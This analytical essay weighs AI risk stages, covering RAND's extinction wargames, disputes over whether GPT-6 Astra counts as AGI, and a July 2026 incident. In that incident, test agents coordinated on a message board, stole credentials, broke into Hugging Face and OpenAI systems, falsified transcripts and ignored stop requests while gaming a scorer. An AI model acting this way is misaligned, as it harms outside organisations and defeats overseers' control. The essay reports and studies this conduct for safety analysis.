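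Pathogens worried RAND's researchers more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the attacker would have to find and kill the people in them. The researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, and they did not rule it out.

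Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this "a true extinction threat" but states that it is unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to organise chemical production on a vast scale and keep it hidden for long enough.

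The team used these scenarios to identify four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them. The table applies these requirements to a narrow design tool and to people who use one. The judgements in the last two columns are inferred from the cases above and are not RAND's.

| What RAND's team thinks an AI would need | Narrow design tool | People using the tool |
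|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No | Possible, but very few people want this |
| Control of key physical systems | No | Only what they can buy, build or break into |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | No | To some extent |
| The ability to continue without human support | No | Doubtful, since they need food, power and medicine too |

The last row describes the most serious obstacle for human attackers. As society collapsed, they would lose the supplies and transport they needed to reach the survivors, and they might die of their own pathogen. RAND's team concluded that extinction would not be "a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking" it in any of the three scenarios, and that even such an actor would face significant constraints. If this is right, the entries in the 2018 catalogue in which narrow AI ends humanity through somebody's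 mistake are less plausible.

The study is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a superintelligence might find a method that three researchers at RAND did not think of. This limitation matters less for narrow tools, because the people using them would have to think of the method themselves.

A bigger problem is that Vermeer's team defined success as the death of every human, so the study leaves open whether a catastrophe could permanently destroy civilization, which would also be existential. The researchers acknowledge that the survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people remained to rebuild. They add that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone.

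### Human misuse and the timing of the danger

The evidence is therefore against the severity claim in its usual form. A narrow tool could credibly contribute to a global catastrophe, although none has done so and the 2022 experiment alone doesn't establish that one could. The ANI row in the three-stage table is right about the cause, since a person must choose the act and carry it out, but it understates how severe the harm could be.

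A defender of the model can accept this and still argue that existential risk belongs to the later stages. On this view, the first stage is worse than the table suggests, but global catastrophes are not existential, and an AGI or a superintelligence fits RAND's four requirements much better than a program that designs molecules. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on direct extinction.

But this defence makes the timing depend on how many people are able and willing to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill and equipment to cause a global catastrophe, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of trying in any given year. We should expect one attempt a century. If better tools and cheaper equipment raise the number of capable people to 100,000, each with the same chance of trying, we should expect one attempt a year. These numbers are invented, but the danger in the example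 grows a hundredfold without any AI reaching a new stage. If one of those attempts left civilization too weak to survive the next disaster, the existential catastrophe would have started in the age of narrow AI.

If AI increases the number of people who could cause a global catastrophe, protection has to begin when that increase begins, rather than when AGI arrives. The defender might reply that human malice is older than AI and should not count as an AI risk at all, since nuclear weapons have given a few people the means to cause such a catastrophe for decades. That reply does not help a government decide when to act.

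Some precautions don't require anyone to know an AI system's stage. AI developers already link some safeguards to biological and chemical abilities. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote the commentary accompanying the phage study in *Science*, want the law to require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen orders for dangerous sequences, according to Xinhua. Such safeguards are currently voluntary. Screening would apply whether a biologist, a genome language model or an AGI had written the sequence.

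## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the briefing on the model by welcoming people to the start of the AGI era. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived". These statements are a good test of the claim that we can recognize which stage AI has reached. If we can, we should be able to tell whether Brockman and Huang are right.

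*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison by AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, reports that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it or a standard of evidence. Brockman's claim was also tentative. He thought people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI came into being, possibly with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Hornet, a newsletter by a chief executive who also researches AGI, reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than a single threshold. Both men have a commercial interest in whether Astra is considered AGI, since OpenAI sells access to Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need.

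The replies were more cautious. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, had just published excellent results for Astra, but warned that even a near-perfect score on its latest test would not prove that a system is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, responded to Huang by citing a test he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It has ten very different tasks, and they would take success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. AGI Society concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, although researchers have been proposing tests since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950.

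Two researchers who helped to establish the field were unconvinced for other reasons. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is weak evidence against Brockman's claim, because most definitions of AGI require a machine only to match a highly skilled human, not to do things that no human can. The creative spark is Goertzel's one example of something he has that Astra lacks. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to learn by reading the whole internet, or use as much computing power on simple questions as today's systems do.

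It also matters which system people are judging. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that it then used Astra to formalise and verify the result. The proof still awaits independent scrutiny. AGI Society reasonably objects to crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

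### Outperforming humans at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the obvious standard for a claim by OpenAI's president, and the published results do not show that Astra meets it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. AGI Society lists these figures without human scores, so they do not show whether Astra does the work better or worse than people.

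People could also disagree about which work counts. Suppose that 40 per cent of paid work is physical and that a program outperforms humans at 70 per cent of the rest. It would then outperform them at 42 per cent of all paid work, which is not "most", but it would qualify if physical work were excluded. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

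The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that outperforming humans at most work is a property of the world, not of an AI system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a category error. Whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They think society shouldn't and won't allow this, in which case no AI can do the whole job, however capable it is. They add that the human work AI is compared with keeps changing, because when machines make a task cheap, its economic value falls and people move to tasks that machines haven't taken over.

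OpenAI may not have kept to one definition either. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper rejects profit as a measure because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions.

### Performance levels with percentile cut-offs

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance is measured against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults fluent in English.

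| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
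| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be ASI) |

The placements date from 2023, and a September 2025 revision renamed one level but still listed no general system above Emerging. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional, and the view that language models are already AGI at Emerging. Some of the dispute over Astra is therefore about which level should count as AGI, and someone who calls Astra an Emerging AGI may agree on the facts with someone who says it falls short of the charter's definition.

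The grid doesn't settle the remaining dispute because it comes without a test. A system's level is the one it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks or the proportion. A system might perform at the Expert level on 30 tasks out of 100, at the Competent level on 25 and at the Emerging level on 45. It would be at least Competent on 55 tasks, which makes it a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but an Emerging AGI if "most" means 90 per cent. Morris and colleagues expect the right proportion to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent and still fail at some things.

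They think it is simpler to show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, since this only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This is true of a system with large gaps in its abilities. It is less helpful for a system near the border, because if the pass mark is below 100 per cent, a few failures don't rule out AGI until somebody decides how many are too many.

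*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, outlines a test. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty. The published profiles are for hypothetical systems, and in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues considered the available tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

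Burnell and colleagues also compare AI with adults who have a secondary education, whereas the 2023 grid compares it only with people who have the relevant skill. A program that drafts contracts better than 95 per cent of the first group might still be worse than nearly every lawyer, so it would rate high in their profile and low in the grid. Both comparisons are valid, but reporting that an AI has reached "the 95th percentile" means little without naming the group.

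Morris and colleagues also use their levels to organise risks. Below Expert AGI, they expect most risk to come from what people do with AI. They associate Expert AGI with job losses, and they think existential dangers are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. This more detailed version of the three-stage model has the same weakness, because nobody can use it to assess Astra without knowing Astra's level. Morris and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on the level alone, warning that a system could be dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Two systems at the same level could differ in this respect.

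### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They divide cognition into ten domains, weight each at 10 per cent, and adapt human tests for AI systems. A system that scores 100 per cent in total counts as AGI.

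The scores behind GPT-5's total of 57 per cent are very uneven. GPT-5 earned all 10 points each in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 in general knowledge and 7 in solving unfamiliar problems. It earned 6 for hearing and speech, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows, and 3 for speed. It earned 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience.

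The paper scores no model later than GPT-5, so it does not settle whether Astra is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in October 2025 that a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. Even a published score for Astra could be disputed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, notes that people with no stake in AI determine the psychological theory, but whoever runs the tests still chooses how to adapt them, how to weight the domains and under what conditions to test memory. For instance, an examiner could give full marks for memory to a system that looks up its own notes, or could decide that looking things up is not remembering.

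The total can also mislead when nobody disputes the scores. Take a system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage:

9 × 10 + 0 = 90 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues use this example themselves and compare the system's condition to amnesia. If a firm employed the system as a bookkeeper and the manager explained on Monday how the firm treats late invoices, the system would have lost the explanation by Tuesday. It might know more about accounting than anyone else at the firm, but it could never get better at this particular job. A second system that remembered everything but was completely deaf would also score 90 per cent, yet it would be far more useful to the firm, because a bookkeeper who works with documents hardly needs to hear.

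People can partly work around the amnesia by pasting the firm's rules into every conversation or letting the system search its old files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to compensate for a weakness, which makes the system look more general than it is. They think these workarounds are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

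How much the lack of memory between sessions reduces the danger depends on the harm. It would seriously handicap a system trying to deceive its operators for a year, because the system would have to remember what it had told them. It would hardly matter for a harm that takes one session. The drug-discovery software in the 2022 experiment, for example, finished within six hours.

A system with a lower total can even be more dangerous than one with a higher total. A system with full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and working memory, and none for anything else, would total 50 per cent, while a system that scored 6 out of 10 in every domain would total 60. The first would probably be more dangerous if used to break into a computer network, because the attack takes skill with text and code but no musical ability. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point when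 they list types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks.

If engineers enabled the forgetful system to remember past events, its score would rise by only 10 points, from 90 to 100. But it could then apply its abilities in the other nine domains, where it already had full marks, to projects that last for months. Anyone who followed only the total score would see a small improvement when the system's practical abilities grew most.

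A different average could avoid this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the domain scores lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. If we multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, any zero makes the result zero, so the forgetful system drops from 90 per cent to zero. This is no better a guide to danger, because a system that is superhuman in nine domains but scores zero in the tenth would get the same result as a pocket calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile and not only the total, which seems right. The profile shows which tasks and harms are within a system's reach, though not whether the system is AGI.

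### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. It places the system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without written instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal, and plan its actions. A harness is the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its actions. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models.

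The adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, which raises the same model's score by 37.2 percentage points. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, so it wasn't simply trying everything until something worked.

Burnell and colleagues anticipated the difficulty six months earlier. They prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But they admit that the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on its harness, which is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

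The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is more relevant for judging danger, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will use the best harness available. A model's measured ability can also increase after its release, without any change to the model, whenever somebody writes better software around it. If a stage depends on measured ability, the model's stage could then change too.

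Neither score makes Astra an AGI, as ARC Prize said. The test measures the ability to learn new skills in game-like environments. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten domains, and the kind of abstract reasoning that the ARC tests measure is part of only one.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies each definition to Astra. The verdicts are inferences from the published results, except that ARC Prize gave its own.

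| Standard | What it requires | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas) | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes, and so were the language models of 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Morris and colleagues | For Competent AGI, at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | At least Emerging AGI; undecided above that, because there is no agreed benchmark |
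| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten cognitive domains | Undecided; GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with nothing for long-term memory storage |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No score is sufficient on its own | Not proved by 62.7 or 99.9 per cent |

Brockman and Huang are clearly right on one definition, but AI would have met that definition three years before their announcement. The Hornet instead uses four thresholds of increasing difficulty and reaches a mixed verdict. It judges that AI has reached the lowest, reasoning with knowledge, but is still a long way from acting reliably in the world and has neither inner experience nor moral capacities. The author's research on these thresholds is still in peer review, and it is unclear why a machine would need inner experience to be generally intelligent. Still, the verdict fits the pattern that people who agree about what Astra can do disagree about whether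 it is AGI.

Further tests could show whether Astra has a long-term memory or outperforms most accountants, but not whether a system must meet either condition to count as AGI. The recognition claim therefore fails here partly because we lack results and partly because "AGI" has no agreed meaning.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AGI is not a milestone, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change what businesses, governments or safety researchers do. They were writing after OpenAI released o3, which the economist Tyler Cowen had already called AGI. Counting the claims about language models in 2023 and Astra in 2026, people have now said at least three times that AGI has arrived.

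Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, though people often expect the two to be similar. The bomb was a real milestone because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and because it immediately affected the war and then world politics. They think AGI will have no observable moment of arrival and no immediate impact.

On observability, they argue that there are three kinds of definition of AGI, each with a serious fault. Some are about impact on the world, like the one in OpenAI's charter. We can apply these only after AI has spread through the economy, so they give no warning. Others are about what happens inside the machine, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe this directly, and whenever they have used behaviour as a stand-in, engineers have built systems that pass the test without the inner qualities it was meant to detect. The third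 and most common kind is about behaviour in controlled settings, usually scores on benchmarks. These definitions encourage companies to build systems that do well on the benchmark but aren't necessarily useful.

The case of Astra mostly supports this. The charter is hard to apply until Astra has been at work for some time, Bach's objection is about how a system learns rather than what it does, and the other standards in the table depend on test performance. But a flawed test can still be informative. Hendrycks and colleagues require systems to solve types of task rather than fixed sets of questions, and suggest rephrasing questions to catch a model that has only memorised the answers. This reduces the problem of training for the test, but it doesn't show that a system with good results will also perform well in a real office.

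Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would have no immediate impact because electricity, computers and the internet took decades to transform the economy. Firms have to develop useful products, train workers and reorganise themselves, and governments have to adapt the law. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and the period was extraordinary because growth continued for decades. They apply the same reasoning to competition between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones in AI models, a gap that matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive. The country that uses AI most effectively would gain more than the one that builds AGI first.

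Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AGI would cause mass unemployment overnight, but a much weaker reason to expect catastrophes to come slowly. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to satisfy regulators, retrain its doctors and decide who is liable for mistakes, while a criminal using the same model to attack the hospital does not. Only one attacker has to adopt the technology, not a whole industry, and the harm is done once the attack succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about catastrophic risk, that an AI's capability does not give it power unless people allow it to act. They may be right, but the history of electricity is not evidence for this argument.

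They also admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They want early warning of it because it might produce sudden effects. They think a warning about AGI would not be a substitute, since a system could meet a definition of AGI and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

### Vague borders and degrees of generality

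In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a reply that applies to arguments of this kind, which is that a category can be real even if its boundary is vague. Nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night, but midnight is certainly night, and drivers are right to plan for the dark. Similarly, a machine that did every cognitive task better than any human would be an AGI on almost any definition, and borderline cases such as Astra do not make that machine less possible or important.

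This is a sound reply to anyone who concludes from the variety of definitions that "AGI" refers to nothing. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat the variety as a symptom and argue mainly from the absence of a sudden impact. They could accept that the region is real and still deny that anything special happens at its boundary.

The reply also leaves a practical problem, which is how long the borderline period lasts. If AI entered it in 2023, when serious researchers first called it AGI, and has not clearly left it by late 2026, the period has already lasted more than three years. Suppose a government needs two years to set up a safeguard and wants it in place before AGI is beyond dispute. It has more than enough time if it starts when the first credible claims appear, but it will be two years late if it waits until nobody disagrees. The vague border is therefore a problem mainly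 for those who postpone action until the experts agree.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas offers a different challenge, because he thinks a real change in kind has already happened. A language model is trained only to predict the next word, but doing this well across all kinds of text requires it to learn a great deal about the world. People can therefore ask it to do an open-ended range of things it wasn't trained to do. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to everything else. He grants that humans are different, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

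If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to deny that AGI involves a discontinuity in what AI systems are like. A chess engine plays only chess, and no amount of improvement would have made it able to draft letters. But his view supports the other half of their argument. On his account, AGI has existed for years, and there was no obvious upheaval when it arrived. The three-stage model would then be wrong about the middle stage, because generality by itself did not bring the mass unemployment or concentration of power that the model associates with AGI. A defender could reply that the early models were too unreliable to cause upheaval. Morris and colleagues make a similar point when they insist that generality must come with adequate performance. The reply is fair, but a defender who makes it concedes that the danger depends on how well a system does particular things and not only on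 whether it is general.

The choice between "narrow" and "general" may be too crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees. Their scale has five degrees above a baseline of zero: mastery of one task, a group of related tasks, several domains, most human cognitive domains, and all human cognitive domains. AlphaGo is at the first degree and Waymo's self-driving car is at the second. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that can use tools, are both at the third. AGI has no obvious starting point on this scale, because someone who requires it to do "most" tasks would accept the fourth degree, while someone who requires all tasks would accept only the fifth.

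Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate the same systems on how independently they act and how much they can affect their surroundings. Waymo's car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but ranks two degrees higher on both measures, because it makes its own decisions in traffic and can physically injure people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is no more general than ChatGPT-3.5 by their ratings, so someone tracking only generality would have missed that it acts more independently and can have more effect on its surroundings, since it can operate a computer.

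A company can assess particular abilities without settling the argument about AGI. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity while the company's president was still describing AGI as gray and fuzzy.

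## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, about eight weeks before OpenAI released Astra, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a language model running in software that lets it act over many steps, for example by writing and running programs. No human told these agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it ended.

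The three-stage table lists "the system itself" as the cause of harm only in the row for superintelligence. These agents were far from superintelligent, and there was no agreement that they were even AGI. The incident therefore tests whether an AI has to reach a late stage before it acts against the wishes of the people running it.

### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other, a research model of similar size that OpenAI did not intend to release, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports a later OpenAI statement that Astra was not involved.

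The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were not supposed to reach the internet or one another.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to pass. On July 8, one of them found that it could leave messages in a service that all the agents used to install software, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50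 agents were writing to each other there.

The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. On July 10, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to break in. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90 per cent of those that had already been on the message board for at least four hours.

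Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19 about activity inside the company's own network. On July 20, staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

### Breaking in to pass a test

The agents already knew how to generate the correct flag for any task, having worked it out within hours of the first message. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. On an impossible task, no honest attempt could satisfy that check. METR thinks most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it.

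OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler kind of cheating, looking up the solutions. METR's figures are consistent with both motives. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. METR produced these figures with an AI classifier and had no time to check them closely, so the exact split is uncertain. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test result and had no hostility toward Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

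The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. METR bases its claims about what they knew or wanted on the reasoning that the models write out before they act. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another, apparently the one that had found the credentials, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered the email manipulative. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

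The details may be unreliable. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The break-in itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face reconstructed it independently. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which is based on about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and 13.

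### The damage and the response

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts, though it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

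The agents also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and they used exposed accounts on other outside services. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned to OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 they had administrator control of one research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier warnings. Agents built a first message board during training in May. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using it and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the service that hosted the board.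 OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. It restarted the tests on July 7 without understanding what the board had been for, and a new board appeared the next day.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disabled ExploitGym, locked away the research model and stopped all work with it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors must now check the models' reasoning during all such training and testing that involves tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved the monitoring system using knowledge of this incident, so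 the estimate is a less reliable guide to how early it would catch a different one.

### Skill, autonomy, access and numbers

The agents needed to be good at hacking, but not better than every human. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the novelty was the attacker's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes". That may slightly understate the agents' skill, since they discovered several previously unreported flaws. But skilled human hackers find such flaws too, and the attack did not depend on a broad range of abilities.

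Autonomy mattered because the agents kept working. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which helps with hard problems that can be solved. When a problem can't be solved, a persistent agent tries the sensible methods and then moves on to other methods. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to end up on the message board the more reasoning they were allowed to do, and it had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do.

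Access is the only property that has been tested in something close to an experiment. After the incident, OpenAI designed a test of how often a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. These results are preliminary and OpenAI's own. But even if the true factor is 10, a model's stage can't explain the difference, because the model was no less intelligent when it behaved better.

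The number of copies is easy to overlook, because people usually ask what "the model" can do. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment, and that their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 0.1 per cent for one agent, about 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99.99 per cent for 10,000. Real copies of one model tend to try the same things, so the true figures would rise more slowly. But a test on a single agent could easily suggest that the environment was safe when it was almost certain to fail in use.

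The message board then made one agent's discovery available to all the others. Agents also used it to run experiments that none could do alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treats that answer. On the board, agents that were nearly finished agreed to submit in ways that would send the others information about the scorer, even at the risk of failing their own tasks. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

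However, the agents did not always cooperate. OpenAI describes agents blocking each other's work and ignoring requests to stop. Coordination clearly helped them break into Hugging Face, but METR is unsure how much it helped overall, since the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

None of the stage definitions takes into account how many copies of a model are running. A model gets the same place in Morris and colleagues' grid, and the same score from Hendrycks and colleagues, whether a company runs one copy or 10,000. Both schemes are designed to measure ability, but the danger in July also depended on how many agents OpenAI ran, for how long, and with which safeguards.

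### Partial loss of control before AGI

The incident does not fit any single row of the three-stage table. The agents chose the target themselves, which fits the row for superintelligence, but the harm was smaller than most of the harms the table lists for narrow AI.

The break-in does not fit the ANI row, which covers systems that people built and ran badly. OpenAI was responsible, since it set impossible tasks, removed safeguards and missed warnings. But unlike a crash caused by a badly built self-driving car, the incident involved 700 agents agreeing on a goal that nobody gave them. Calling the research model an AGI would not solve the problem either. The stage would have become known only after the break-in, and the middle row would still be wrong that harm comes mostly from the people who control the system.

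Loss of control is better understood as a matter of degree. It ranges from a program that an operator stops a second after it does something unwanted to one that nobody can ever stop. The severity of cases in between depends on how long the system acts without permission, how far it spreads and how hard it is to shut down. The July agents used their second message board for 11 days before OpenAI's alarm, reached several outside organisations, and were easy to shut down once people knew about them. On this view, people can begin to lose control of AI well before AGI. OpenAI is more cautious about the term, calling the incident a "warning shot" and describing "real loss of control" as something that more capable models could make possible.

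Other cases from 2026 suggest that the break-in was not isolated. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at most about one run in six included such an action. OpenAI says that the institute's incident was separate from its own. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. These cases make it hard to blame one company or model. However, the three main cases are poor evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary use, because most of what is known about them comes from cyber tests, in which people ask agents to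 hack.

The opposite reading is that the three-stage model correctly predicted bounded harm from early systems. Hugging Face detected the attack, largely with its own AI tools, and ended it within about two and a half days of the first intrusion. Nothing in the incident resembles an AI fighting to survive. METR found that the agents often tried to get past automated security checks but seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, and that some gave up their own chances for the benefit of the group. An agent whose goal is a passing score has no reason to continue once it has one. A partial loss of control does not have to lead to the extreme case.

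People deserve only part of the credit for stopping the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all of the main coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process killed them. The attack had therefore lost most of its force a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

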